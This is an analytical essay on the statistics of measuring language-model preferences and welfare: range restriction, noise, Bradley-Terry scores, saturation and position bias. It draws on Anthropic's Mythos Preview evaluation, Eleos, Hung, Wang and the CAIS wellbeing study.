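All of these correlations depend on which tasks are in the pool. For all four models whose ranked tasks Anthropic describes, the bottom 20 tasks were mostly requests to harm people. The judge presumably also gave such requests low marks for helpfulness, so the gap between harmful and other tasks may account for part of the correlation between preference and helpfulness. Anthropic also deliberately added high-agency tasks, which widened the range of agency and made it easier to detect a correlation between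 preference and agency that might not have appeared in a pool of everyday requests.

These correlations also don't separate one attribute from another. Judged difficulty correlated .83 with complexity and .76 with novelty, and Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. The task families in the later system cards are a clear improvement because one attribute changes while the others stay fixed.

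#### Changing the question

Anthropic repeated the evaluation with different wordings. The standard prompt told the model that the choice was entirely up to it. One variant was more casual and didn't ask the model to complete the task it chose. Another said that other agents would do the leftover tasks, and three more asked the model to complete whatever seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. Except for the "helpful" wording, the ratings from different wordings all correlated between .73 and .89 with one another. The ranking by helpfulness correlated only .48 with the ranking by preference.

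Anthropic concludes that the model's preferences are fairly robust to rewording, but that the tasks it prefers to do differ from those it rates most helpful. That seems right for the pool of tasks as a whole. How well the conclusion holds for ordinary tasks depends on how much the harmful tasks contribute to the correlation, since they presumably rank last under every wording.

The formula for mixed groups shows roughly how large this contribution could be. The table assumes that 10% of the tasks are harmful and that the correlation and spread are the same within both groups. The gap between the groups is invented because Anthropic does not report it.

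| Reported correlation, all tasks | Within groups, if the gap is 2 standard deviations | Within groups, if the gap is 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| .89 | .85 | .73 |
| .73 | .63 | .34 |
| .48 | .29 | −.27 |

With a gap of 2 standard deviations, the correlations barely change. With a gap of 4, scores from the less similar wordings correlate only moderately across ordinary tasks, and tasks with higher helpfulness scores have, if anything, lower preference scores. Anthropic could settle this by computing the same correlations without the harmful tasks.

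### Eleos and the nonharmful tasks

Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, looked at nonharmful tasks separately. It tested two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview before release, and the same system card summarises its findings. The model's reports about which tasks it prefers were largely consistent, but among nonharmful tasks they only weakly predicted which tasks it would choose to perform.

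This is compatible with Anthropic's statement, in the overview of the welfare findings, that the model's self-reports tend to correlate well with its behaviour. If Mythos Preview reports disliking harmful tasks and also avoids them, its reports and choices will correlate well in any pool with enough harmful tasks, but may correlate weakly in other pools.

The system card does not attribute the weak prediction to range restriction. Doing so would be speculative, because the card doesn't give the spread of the reported preferences or the correlation between reports and choices, either with or without harmful tasks. Those four numbers would help a lot in testing this explanation. With the ratio of the two spreads and the overall correlation, one can calculate the correlation expected among nonharmful tasks if all the tasks follow the same linear relationship. If the actual correlation is close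 to that value, the narrower range is enough to explain the weak prediction. If it is much lower, the model's reports mostly distinguish harmful tasks from other tasks and carry little information about the differences among the others.

Comparing the slopes would also help. If harmful and nonharmful tasks lie on the same line, a given difference in reported preference should go with the same difference in choices in both sets. A much flatter slope among nonharmful tasks would count against range restriction as the main explanation.

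The appropriate reference pool also depends on the question. The full set of tasks is a reasonable pool for testing whether Mythos Preview's reports are connected to its behaviour at all, and leaving out the harmful tasks restricts the range. But most of what people ask of a model is harmless, so the nonharmful tasks are the reference pool for someone who wants to use the reports to assign it everyday work it likes. The weak prediction is then the relevant result, and a higher correlation that includes requests for sabotage would be misleading.

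#### Signs of another explanation

A narrow range alone doesn't easily explain one of Eleos's findings. Mythos Preview tends to report preferring creative and complex tasks, but doesn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. If choices were linearly related to reports, the model should still be somewhat more likely to choose the types of task it reports preferring, however narrow the range. A narrow range makes that difference smaller and harder to see, but it doesn't make reports and choices diverge in the same direction for a whole type of task. Eleos describes these patterns as weak but reliable, so they probably account for only part of the gap between reports and choices.

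They also seem inconsistent with Anthropic's own evaluation, in which Mythos Preview stood out for choosing complex tasks. Perhaps the two tests measured different things. Anthropic asked the model to choose a task and then complete it, but elsewhere in the card it discusses task preferences under the heading of self-reports and says that it took the responses at face value. If choosing between two descriptions is much like reporting a preference, the high correlations between Anthropic's wordings show that the model gives consistent reports, which Eleos also found. Those correlations would then be poor evidence of what the model does when it picks its own work.

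Other studies suggest that such details matter. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tracked models as they explored freely, then added costs and rewards. It found robust correlations between stated preferences and behaviour, but only for certain models, and more clearly in some conditions than in others. *do llms have stable preferences*, a follow-up to Anthropic's earlier welfare experiments, found that task ratings were inconsistent between free-form answers and structured output. Both differences can arise without a change in the range of tasks.

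In the study of values by Mahajan and colleagues, the two measures differ by design. The stated ranking comes from abstract questions about which of two values is more important to uphold. The revealed ranking comes from 3,000 dilemmas, in which choosing an action counts as a win for every value that supports it and a loss for every value that supports the alternative. The revealed scores therefore depend on which values appear together in the dilemmas. The researchers convert the scores to ranks, which, like standardised scores, do not show the original spread, so readers cannot check for a narrow range from the ranks alone.

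Eleos also ran a test in which the set-up clearly changed the result. Mythos Preview writes cheerful corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but it declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It did not do so with other mundane tasks. A study that only gave instructions would record the same behaviour for every corporate-prose task, so it could find no correlation with preference.

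## Noise counts for more when real differences are small

A model that makes the same comparisons twice will get slightly different preference scores, because its answers are partly random. This hardly matters if its real preferences are far apart. If they are close together, the same amount of randomness can reorder the whole ranking, and a ranking that is mostly due to chance will not correlate strongly with other measures.

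Reliability measures how serious the problem is. Treat each measured score as a real score plus noise that is unrelated to it. If $s_T$ is the spread of the real scores and $s_E$ the spread of the noise, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{s_T^2}{s_T^2 + s_E^2}$$

A reliability of .80 means that real differences account for 80% of the variance in the measured scores.

### What noise does to correlations and slopes

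Random noise doesn't systematically change how scores and outcomes vary together, so the numerator of Pearson's $r$ stays about the same. But it increases the spreads in the denominator. Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out the consequence in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of } x \times \text{reliability of } y}$$

If reliability is .80 for the scores and .50 for the outcome, a true correlation of .60 appears as .38. This reduction is called attenuation.

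Noise in the scores also flattens the regression slope, multiplying it by the reliability of $x$. (Noise in the outcome makes the slope less certain but not flatter.) So the slope is less dependable than it seemed when selection was the only problem. In the example of the judges' ratings, quality rose by 3 points per 100 Elo points both in the pool, where scores had a spread of 200 points, and in the narrow set, where they had a spread of 80. If measurement adds noise with a spread of 49 Elo points, the slope falls to 2.8 in the pool and 2.2 in the narrow set.

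The narrow set suffers more because the noise is the same size in both sets while the real differences are not. If $u$ is the ratio of the measured spreads and the noise is constant, then

$$\text{reliability in the narrow set} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{reliability in the pool}}{u^2}$$

With a reliability of .90 in the pool, noise makes up 10% of the variance. Halving the measured spread leaves a quarter of the variance. The same noise now makes up 40% of it, so reliability falls to .60. The real spread falls to 0.41 of its original size. At a $u$ of 0.32, the formula gives a reliability of zero, because noise alone would produce that much spread.

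The formula applies if researchers select options by a criterion unrelated to the noise. If they select by the measured scores, noise also affects which options they pick, since some fall in the chosen range only because of a few odd answers.

### The standard error of a Bradley-Terry score

How large is the noise in practice? Take an option that a model compares $n$ times with others whose scores we already know, and that should win each comparison with probability $p$. The standard error of its win rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In the Bradley-Terry model, a small increase in the score raises the win probability by $p(1-p)$ times that increase, so dividing by $p(1-p)$ converts the error into log-odds:

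$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

At even odds, a win rate from 50 comparisons has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, and the win rate changes by 25 points per unit of log-odds. The standard error of the score is therefore 0.28 log-odds, or 49 Elo points. Fifty comparisons is a realistic number, since Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview ran for 50 rounds. This calculation treats the other options' scores as known, which makes little difference if every option is compared with many others but understates the error when comparisons are sparse.

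The table shows how this noise would affect three sets of options. The example uses invented spreads and assumes a true correlation of .60 with the outcome in each set and no noise in the outcome itself.

| Real spread in log-odds | In Elo points | Reliability with 50 comparisons | Observed correlation | Comparisons per option for a reliability of .90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 261 | .97 | .59 | 16 |
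| 0.3 | 52 | .53 | .44 | 400 |
| 0.15 | 26 | .22 | .28 | 1,600 |

The first row is somewhat flattering, because options that far apart rarely meet at even odds and lopsided comparisons are less informative.

If the spread is small because researchers picked similar options, selection and noise both lower the correlation. Selection that narrows the real spread from 1.5 to 0.3 lowers the true correlation from .60 to .15. Noise then brings the observed correlation down to .11, and a study would need more than 600 options to have an 80% chance of detecting that.

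Rules of thumb about the number of comparisons can therefore mislead. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) summarises work on comparative judgement, in which assessors grade essays by comparing pairs of them, and reports that about 10 comparisons per essay are generally enough. That is reasonable for essays of very different quality. With 10 comparisons at even odds, a real spread of 1.5 log-odds between options gives a reliability of .85, but a spread of 0.3 gives only .18.

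Researchers in the same field measure the reliability of Bradley-Terry scores with Scale Separation Reliability. It equals $G^2/(1+G^2)$, where $G$ is the real spread divided by the typical standard error, so it is the ratio defined above in another form. This measure can be too high when an algorithm picks the pairs. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) cites simulations by Bramley in which adaptive selection inflated it, probably because early lucky wins affect which options an option is compared with next, and chance differences become part of the scale. Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm and Anthropic's Swiss tournament both choose pairs based on earlier answers, so for studies like these it would be safer to run the whole procedure twice and compare the results.

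#### Nine comparisons per question

Wang and colleagues have much less data per option. Their main set of questions, from Quora and similar ones, has ten categories of 20 questions each. Each question is compared with only nine others, one from every other category. If the model answers each pair once, the standard error of a question's score is at least 116 Elo points. Each category has 180 comparisons, which lowers the standard error of its score to about 26 points.

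The median rank correlation between two models' scores is higher for categories (.79) than for single questions (.63). For occupational tasks, it rises only from .46 for single tasks to .53 for industry sectors, even though a sector has 20 times as many comparisons as a task. So noise is probably not the main reason models disagree about occupational tasks, but the sector correlations are imprecise because there are only nine sectors.

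Another limitation of the design affects correlations across all 200 questions. The questions are split into 20 groups of ten, and a model never compares questions from different groups. The groups are on a common scale only because the fitting procedure includes a penalty that pulls every score towards zero. If one group happened to contain ten unusually attractive questions, the scores would not reflect that.

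### More repeats do not remove the effect of wording

Researchers can estimate reliability without knowing the real scores. They split the answers randomly into two halves, fit scores to each half, and correlate the two sets. Because each half has only half the data, this correlation is too low, and the Spearman-Brown formula, as *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives it, corrects for that:

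$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

In the second row of the table, each half would have 25 comparisons per option. The halves would correlate at .36, which the formula converts to the .53 shown.

If both halves use the same prompt, comparing them measures only sampling noise, the randomness that makes a model answer the same question differently each time. Asking the question more times reduces this noise. But a model may also rank options differently because a prompt says "enjoyable" instead of "engaging", or asks for a rating instead of a choice. Repeating the same prompt doesn't remove this effect, so the halves can agree almost perfectly on a ranking that another wording would overturn. To detect the effect, researchers have to fit separate scores for each wording and correlate them.

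Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a large gap between the two kinds of reliability. The 25 models each answered 300 questionnaire items about their own habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests, 30 times. Their scores correlated at .965 or higher across runs. Across models, however, scores on direct statements had an average correlation of −.07 with scores on multiple-choice scenarios about the same habits.

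The self-reports also barely matched how human raters described the models' writing, with an average correlation of .09. The human ratings were noisy, with reliabilities of .31 to .62, but a perfect relation would still have produced a correlation of .55 to .78. Noise explains the result least well for caution, which people rated most reliably and which had a correlation of −.14. It is a better explanation for verbosity, where the correlation of .40 was 71% of the maximum that the noise allowed.

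#### Hung's comparison of question formats

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured both kinds of variation in one study of preferences. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, free time and human oversight, in five formats, five times each. In the usual format, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted such a choice. In two more, it collected points until the stated downside of doing so became too great, with the downside described in numbers or in words. In the last, it directly gave an exchange rate between outcomes. The main analysis covers five models because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

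After putting all formats on the same scale, Hung divided the variance in the scores as follows:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferences that the models have in common | 17.9% |
| Preferences specific to one model | 2.7% |
| Effects of the format that are the same for all models | 29.7% |
| Effects of the format that differ between models | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 31.1% |

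Call the real variance $R$, the variance due to format $F$ and the variance between repeats $E$. With $f$ formats and $n$ repeats in each, the reliability of the average score is

$$\frac{R}{R + \dfrac{F}{f} + \dfrac{E}{f\,n}}$$

More repeats shrink only the last term. Hung wants to know how models differ from one another, and for those differences $R$ is 2.7 and $F$ is 18.6. Five formats with five repeats each give a reliability of .35. Doubling the repeats raises this to .38, while doubling the formats instead raises it to .52. With five formats, reliability would not exceed .42 even with unlimited repeats, and a reliability of .80 would take about 38 formats.

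Reliability is higher for correlations across options within a single model, because preferences that all the models share also count as real differences there. $R$ is then 20.6 and $F$ is 48.3, which gives a reliability of .65 for Hung's five formats and five repeats. But with a single format, reliability could not exceed .30 however often a study repeated its questions. At that limit, a true correlation of .60 would appear as .33.

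Whether format effects count as noise depends on what researchers want to conclude. Hung's choice format and the prediction of that choice produced nearly identical rankings, with a correlation of .99, and the two points games, one using numbers and the other words, correlated .86. Choices correlated only .01 with the numbers game and −.29 with the words game. (Hung can't entirely rule out that the last figure comes from a reversed scale.) Formats whose rankings agree so little are hard to regard as noisy measurements of the same preference. They may measure different things, and averaging them would then not improve the estimate of either. Most of Anthropic's rewordings of its task choice gave far more similar rankings, so researchers who only want to generalise to other choice prompts can expect higher reliability than Hung's figures imply.

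Hung's results for single outcomes also show how much reliability depends on real differences. Models differed a lot in how they felt about human oversight, but hardly at all about running as parallel copies:

| Variance | Human oversight | Parallel copies |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.154 | 0.005 |
| Due to format | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| Between repeats | 0.223 | 0.238 |
| Reliability | .89 | .26 |

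The question about parallel copies was no noisier overall. There was just very little for it to detect.

#### Consistency between resampled answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred how five small models rank 301 values, once from short decisions in everyday dilemmas and once from the order in which the model presented arguments in longer answers. The two rankings correlated only weakly. One model, OLMo 7B, also produced inconsistent rankings when it wrote the longer answers several times. Sampling noise of this kind limits how strongly a ranking can correlate with another, and Nair and Wang suggest that the inconsistency may explain OLMo 7B's weak correlation between formats.

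The other models were more consistent between repeats, so the change of format probably matters more for them. The number of arguments also made a difference, as rankings from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with rankings from answers with 5.

### Comparing models with different reliabilities

Noise is especially a problem when researchers compare one model's correlations with another's, because the same design can produce reliable scores for one model and unreliable scores for the other.

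Wang and colleagues found large preferences in most of their 20 models. Models are more likely to pick the shorter version of a task when the work is tedious than when it is creative. They avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, by an average of 310 Elo points. They most prefer "leisure" questions, which the researchers constructed from what models write when they can write about anything. More capable models have stronger preferences among both Quora-style questions and occupational tasks (a correlation of .55 for the latter). Their choices also contain fewer cycles, with a correlation of −.67 for the Quora-style questions.

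These two trends are related, because weak preferences can produce cycles even when they are perfectly coherent. Suppose a model's scores put A above B and B above C at odds of 1.5 to 1 each, and the model answers once per pair. Its answers will form a cycle 22% of the time by chance, compared with 25% if it had no preferences. At odds of 9 to 1, the figure is 2%. The fall in cycles may therefore be partly due to stronger preferences.

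Position bias is another source of noise that differs between models. Wang and colleagues remove the bias from their scores, but they can't recover the information it destroys. If a model nearly always picks the first option, its answers reveal little about how much it values each option. On occupational tasks, the average bias was 101 Elo points for models that reason before answering and 417 for those that don't. With these biases, the formula above gives standard errors of about 51 and 89 Elo points for 50 comparisons between equally attractive tasks.

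Excluding the models with strong position bias weakens the trend in cycles from −.67 to −.60 for the Quora-style questions, and to −.25 for occupational tasks, which is not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair as a point about coherence, but the cause matters to a researcher who wants to correlate the scores with something else, because position bias can hide preferences a model has.

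More capable models tend to have a wider spread of preferences, and those that reason also have less noise in their scores. Both make the scores more reliable, so they should correlate more strongly with other measures even if the underlying relation is the same in every model.

#### AI Wellbeing

This complicates a finding in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) that different measures of wellbeing agree more as models get larger. The researchers measure what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They leave open whether it feels anything.

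*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how the researchers placed pairs of conversations in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers to score each conversation. They also showed the model one conversation at a time and asked it to rate how happy the conversation had made it feel, from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these self-reports and the scores was .47, and agreement increased with model scale.

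A correlation of .47 could reflect a considerably stronger relation. If both measures had a reliability of .67, a true correlation of .70 would appear as .47. The increase with scale could also occur without any change in the true correlation. If the true correlation were .70 in every model, a small model with reliabilities of .50 for self-reports and .40 for pairwise scores would show a correlation of .31, while a large model with reliabilities of .90 for both would show .63.

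#### Less noise, a wider spread or a closer relation

The Center for AI Safety takes agreement between the measures as a sign that they reflect the same underlying thing. Its best evidence is an intervention in which the researchers optimised texts and images, which they call euphorics, to be as attractive as possible in forced choices. The training used only choices, but the euphorics also raised self-reported happiness and made the tone of the model's responses more positive. Random noise could not produce these effects, so there is some real connection between the measures. But this doesn't show whether the connection is closer in larger models, which is a separate claim.

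*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) expects the connection to strengthen. It argues that models acquire more coherent goals and personas as they develop, so states that resemble welfare should appear more consistently across indicators and explain more of what models do.

There is also evidence that measurement improves with model size. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate their own experience of a task on a numerical scale and then on a verbal one. The two ratings agreed more closely for larger models, such as Claude and GPT. Since only the labels on the scale changed, the most natural explanation is that larger models are less sensitive to wording. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the spread of scores also widens with model size.

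The three explanations predict different patterns as models get larger:

| Explanation | Noise in each measure | Real spread of the scores | Scatter around the line, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Wider spread | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |
| Closer relation | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

A closer relation could also show up as a steeper slope instead of less scatter. More than one of these changes may well happen at once.

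To find out, researchers would need to ask for each self-report several times and in several wordings, split the pairwise choices into halves, and publish the reliabilities for each of the 42 models. They could also collect more answers from small models, which should close much of the gap if sampling noise is responsible. If the spread is responsible, a large model's correlation should drop to a small model's level when researchers use only conversations between which its preferences are as weak as the small model's. If the gap remains in both tests, a closer relation is the most likely explanation.

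#### Agreement about what?

Williams raises a different objection, which would hold even if the measures had no noise. Agreement between measures doesn't establish that they measure anything like pleasure or displeasure. A model might prefer some conversations to others, or judge them better, without finding them pleasant. It might also be playing a character who has feelings, and asking which experience made it happier could encourage this because the question presupposes that it can be happy.

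Role-play could even produce the trend with scale, because a larger model is presumably better at staying in character. Its choices and ratings would then agree more closely without any change in what it feels. The questions behind both measures also use almost the same words about happiness, so the two measures are more similar than, for example, Hung's choices and points games.

Measuring behaviour avoids the problem of shared wording. Ren, Li and colleagues gave models a tool for ending conversations, and models were more likely to use it in conversations with low scores. Williams points out that this correlation was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams also notes that models may have learned which topics are inappropriate, which would lead them both to end those conversations and to report feeling sad about them. Reliability could contribute to the differences between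 models here too, since a model that almost never ends a conversation has hardly any variation in that behaviour to correlate with its scores.

Williams's proposed experiment avoids that problem to some extent. The researchers had trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to read preference scores from a model's internal activity. Williams suggests pushing the activity in the direction the probe identified, while leaving the conversation unchanged, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to end it. Because the experimenter decides how hard to push, the test doesn't depend on how much the scores vary between conversations. Gilg and colleagues, whose work Williams discusses, used a similar method, called steering, on choices between tasks. It changed the choices of Gemma-3-27B as predicted but had no detectable effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. This is some evidence against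 the idea that the relation simply grows closer with model size, though two models from different developers are too few to settle it.

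## Saturated and compressed preference scales

Even without noise, the way researchers turn a model's choices into scores can distort the measurement of its preferences. Saturation occurs when choices are so one-sided that a stronger preference would not change the data. Compression occurs when the mapping from preferences to scores shrinks some differences more than others. In both cases, the range of the scores depends on the method as well as the model.

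### When one option always wins

Suppose a language model chooses A over B ten times out of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this result has a probability of 91% if the scores are 800 Elo points apart and 99% if they are 1,200 points apart. A larger gap always fits slightly better, so no finite gap fits best.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition, proved by Ford in 1957, for every gap to be finite. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other.

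Software usually returns finite scores anyway, because it adds a prior or a penalty that pulls every score towards zero. A common penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared scores. If A wins all $m$ comparisons with B, the fitted gap $d$ in log-odds then satisfies

$$\frac{m}{1 + e^{d}} = \lambda d$$

Nothing in this equation reflects how strongly the model prefers A. The gap depends only on the penalty and the number of questions:

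| Penalty λ | Gap in Elo points after 10 wins out of 10 | After 20 wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 910 | 1,010 |
| 0.1 | 580 | 680 |
| 1 | 280 | 370 |

Ratings that are updated after each comparison have the same problem. If A and B start with equal ratings and A wins every time, they are 221 points apart after ten comparisons with a step size of 32, and 131 points apart with a step size of 16. After a hundred comparisons with a step size of 32, the gap exceeds 600 points.

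A single loss makes the gap finite, but the score then depends heavily on that loss. An option that wins 49 of 50 comparisons against opponents that all have the same rating is 676 points ahead of them. If it wins 48, it is 552 points ahead.

#### Only the order survives

In the extreme case, a model always makes the same choice within a pair, its choices are transitive, and the researcher asks about every pair equally often. With ten options, the favourite wins against nine others, the next against eight, and the last against none. The win counts are evenly spaced whether the model prefers its favourite strongly or only slightly.

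Bradley-Terry scores can't recover the difference. In this design they depend only on the win counts, so two models with the same ranking get identical scores.

Researchers can cause saturation themselves by turning off the randomness in a model's answers. A model that gives "A" a probability of 51% and "B" 49% will then answer "A" every time, just as it would at 99%. Mahajan and colleagues used this setting in their study of stated and revealed values, and argue that the resulting stable rankings reflect genuine propensities. But the setting itself makes identical runs agree, so their agreement doesn't show how strong a preference is. The researchers also varied the wording and order of the options, and answers that stay the same across those changes are better evidence.

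A preference scale can have a high share of unanimous pairs without being saturated. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all ten times in about 74% of Autenrieth's pairs, but with 144 scenarios, most pairs contain options far apart in the ranking. Saturation depends on whether the model still gives mixed answers about neighbouring options, because the gaps between neighbours add up to the whole scale.

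### How position bias compresses preferences

Asking about each pair in both orders prevents position bias from favouring one option, but the bias still affects the scores. Suppose a share $b$ of a model's answers depends only on the slot an option is in, and the remaining answers favour A with probability $P$. If the model picks the first slot with probability $q$ when it ignores the content, it chooses A with probability $(1-b)P + bq$ when A comes first and $(1-b)P + b(1-q)$ when A comes second. The average is

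$$(1-b)P + \frac{b}{2}$$

$q$ drops out, so it makes no difference which slot the model favours. But every preference moves towards 50%:

| Real preference | Observed if b = 0.4 | Observed if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (147 Elo points) | 62% (85) | 58% (56) |
| 95% (512) | 77% (210) | 68% (131) |
| 100% (no upper limit) | 80% (241) | 70% (147) |

When $b$ is 0.6, a 95% preference shrinks to about a quarter of its size in Elo points, and a 70% preference shrinks to 38%. At this value of $b$, no preference can appear larger than 147 points in a direct comparison.

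Adding a constant for the first position to the log-odds, as Wang and colleagues do, undoes only part of this compression. If the model always picks the first slot when it ignores the content, applying their method to each pair separately estimates a 512-point gap as 296 points and a 147-point gap as 91. The constant would fully correct a bias that shifted the log-odds of every answer, but here some answers don't depend on the options at all.

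#### Constant and varying bias

The formula is linear in $P$, so if $b$ is the same for every pair, a correlation based on average win rates changes only because noise has more influence. Converting the win rates to log-odds makes the relation curved, which affects Pearson's $r$ but not the rank order.

The problem is worse when $b$ varies between tasks. Suppose a model prefers task X to a reference task 95% of the time and task Y to the same reference 70% of the time. If $b$ is 0.8 for X and 0.1 for Y, X wins 59% of its comparisons and Y wins 68%. Y now wrongly ranks above X, so Spearman's $\rho$ falls too.

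Position bias does vary a lot. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. In 27 runs with usable records, the share of items for which a model picked the same slot in both orders ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. (This overstates $b$ somewhat, because an unbiased but indifferent model would also pick the same slot twice half the time.)

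Position bias made Llama 3.1 70B appear to favor its own product descriptions less than other models did. Llama chose its own descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, whereas other models chose Llama's descriptions 83% of the time. However, position decided the verdict on 72% of items for Llama, compared with 26% for the other models. Solving the formula for $P$ gives 96% for Llama and 94% for the others, and Żatuchin likewise found a difference of only 2 percentage points among items with the same verdict in both orders.

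The bias can also vary between pairs within one model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds it concentrated where two options are close in utility. This would reverse the distortion in the table, because weak preferences would shrink more than strong ones. If $b$ were 0.6 for the 70% preference but only 0.1 for the 95% preference, the observed gaps would be 56 and 392 points, a ratio of 7 instead of the real ratio of about 3.5.

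Position bias is not always serious. In one of the studies that *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replicates, the model favoured the second statement by less than 4 percentage points, and reversing the order changed about 9% of its verdicts. Scores from the two orders correlated at .982. Fitting the scores separately for each order is an easy way to check whether the bias is serious.

#### Neutral, or stuck on one letter?

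At the extreme, a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly 50% when the labels are swapped half the time, the same score as a model with no preference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* how easily researchers can confuse the two. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, 40 times each, and swapped the labels for half of the answers. They then measured how concentrated the choices were, using an index from 0, when every dilemma splits evenly, to 1, when the model always takes the same side.

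With the formula above, the index for a single dilemma is

$$(1-b)\,|2P - 1|$$

The index multiplies the strength of the preference by the share of answers that depend on content. A low value can reflect a weak preference or a small share of content-dependent answers, and the index alone doesn't show which.

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same majority letter after the labels were swapped on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, including one where it answered "B" 20 times out of 20 under both labellings. Its overall index was 0.34, which makes it look mild and undecided, but its index on the other seven dilemmas was 0.62. These results came from a subscription command-line tool. When Won and colleagues used the developer interface instead, the overall index rose to 0.66 and the share of dilemmas locked to one letter fell from 61% to 39%. Turning on reasoning lowered that share to 22% but left the index about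 the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on every dilemma without reasoning and had an index of 0.06. With reasoning, it was locked on 22% and its index was 0.63.

Won and colleagues don't regard the later figures as the models' true preferences. Through the developer interface, Opus refused to choose in 10% of cases, so the set of answers had changed as well. They also estimate that an indifferent model would appear locked by chance on about 34% of the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 appeared locked on 50%, which was not clearly above that.

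They recommend reporting the share of locked items next to any measure of preference strength. This would also help when comparing models. If more capable models respond more to content, their preferences will look stronger even if they aren't.

### Ratings that bunch on a few values

Direct ratings don't require pairs, but models often give the same few numbers to very different things. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences rather than merely continue text. They compared four open models before and after this training. Each model rated each translation ten times on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used the average as the score.

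Before alignment, the scores were spread out. Afterwards, most were close to 8, and their distributions looked similar even when the distributions of human ratings differed. The researchers measured this bunching with kurtosis, which is high when most values are nearly the same and a few lie far away. For English–German translations, alignment raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.27 to 128, and their correlation with human ratings fell from .33 to .08.

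Across seven language pairs and four models, alignment improved the correlation in 24 of 28 cases, and all four declines were Gemma's. The unaligned models had well-spread scores partly because they followed the instructions badly and answered more or less at random, so a wide spread does not guarantee that scores are informative.

Sato and colleagues also report a correlation of −.60 between kurtosis and agreement with human ratings, and conclude that bunching lowers accuracy. That is plausible, but some of the bunching may reflect real similarity in quality. The human ratings had their highest kurtosis for English–German, where the aligned models also agreed least with people. If most of those translations were similar in quality, range restriction would have lowered the correlations even with a perfect rating scale.

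A similar doubt applies to *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (Li, Qin and Sheng, 2025), which found that Google's Gemini did not distinguish well between research articles when grading them. All 246 articles had appeared in three top journals, so they may have partly deserved similar grades. A set that included some bad articles would test the scale better.

#### Pearson and Spearman under flattening and ties

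Flattening and ties affect the two correlation coefficients differently. Imagine five tasks whose real preference scores are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 500 Elo points, on which a model's accuracy is 80%, 81%, 82%, 83% and 90%. The relation is a perfect straight line. Now replace the real scores with two imperfect measures:

| Measure | Values for the five tasks | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preference | 0, 50, 100, 150, 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
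| Number of wins if the preferred task always wins | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | .88 | 1.00 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | .96 | .71 |

Saturated choices keep the tasks in order but lose the large gap at the top, so only Pearson's $r$ falls. Spearman's $\rho$ falls much more than Pearson's $r$ when ratings are bunched, because the ratings no longer show the order of the other four tasks but still show the large gap. If the outcome depended mainly on the differences among those four, Pearson's $r$ would fall sharply too.

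It is useful to report both Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's $\rho$. A $\rho$ well above $r$ suggests a curved relation or a flattened scale, while an $r$ well above $\rho$ suggests that a few extreme options or many ties are responsible. For coarse scales, another option is the polychoric correlation, which assumes that a normally distributed variable underlies each set of ratings and estimates the correlation between those variables. It can't be estimated if a model gives every option the same rating.

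#### Spreading the ratings out

To reduce bunching, Sato and colleagues tried three ways of making models use more of the scale. Adding randomness to the answers helped, but the models agreed best with people at their default settings. Reweighting the ratings to match a more realistic distribution cut the kurtosis of Mistral's English–German scores from 53 to 3, but their correlation with human ratings also fell, from .20 to .15. For Llama, the correlation rose from .35 to .38.

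Changing the range of the scale worked best, though not consistently. Gemma did better on translations with a scale from 1 to 100 than with one from 0 to 9 (.14 instead of .08). Llama did better at judging English grammar with a scale from 1 to 5 (.25 instead of .18).

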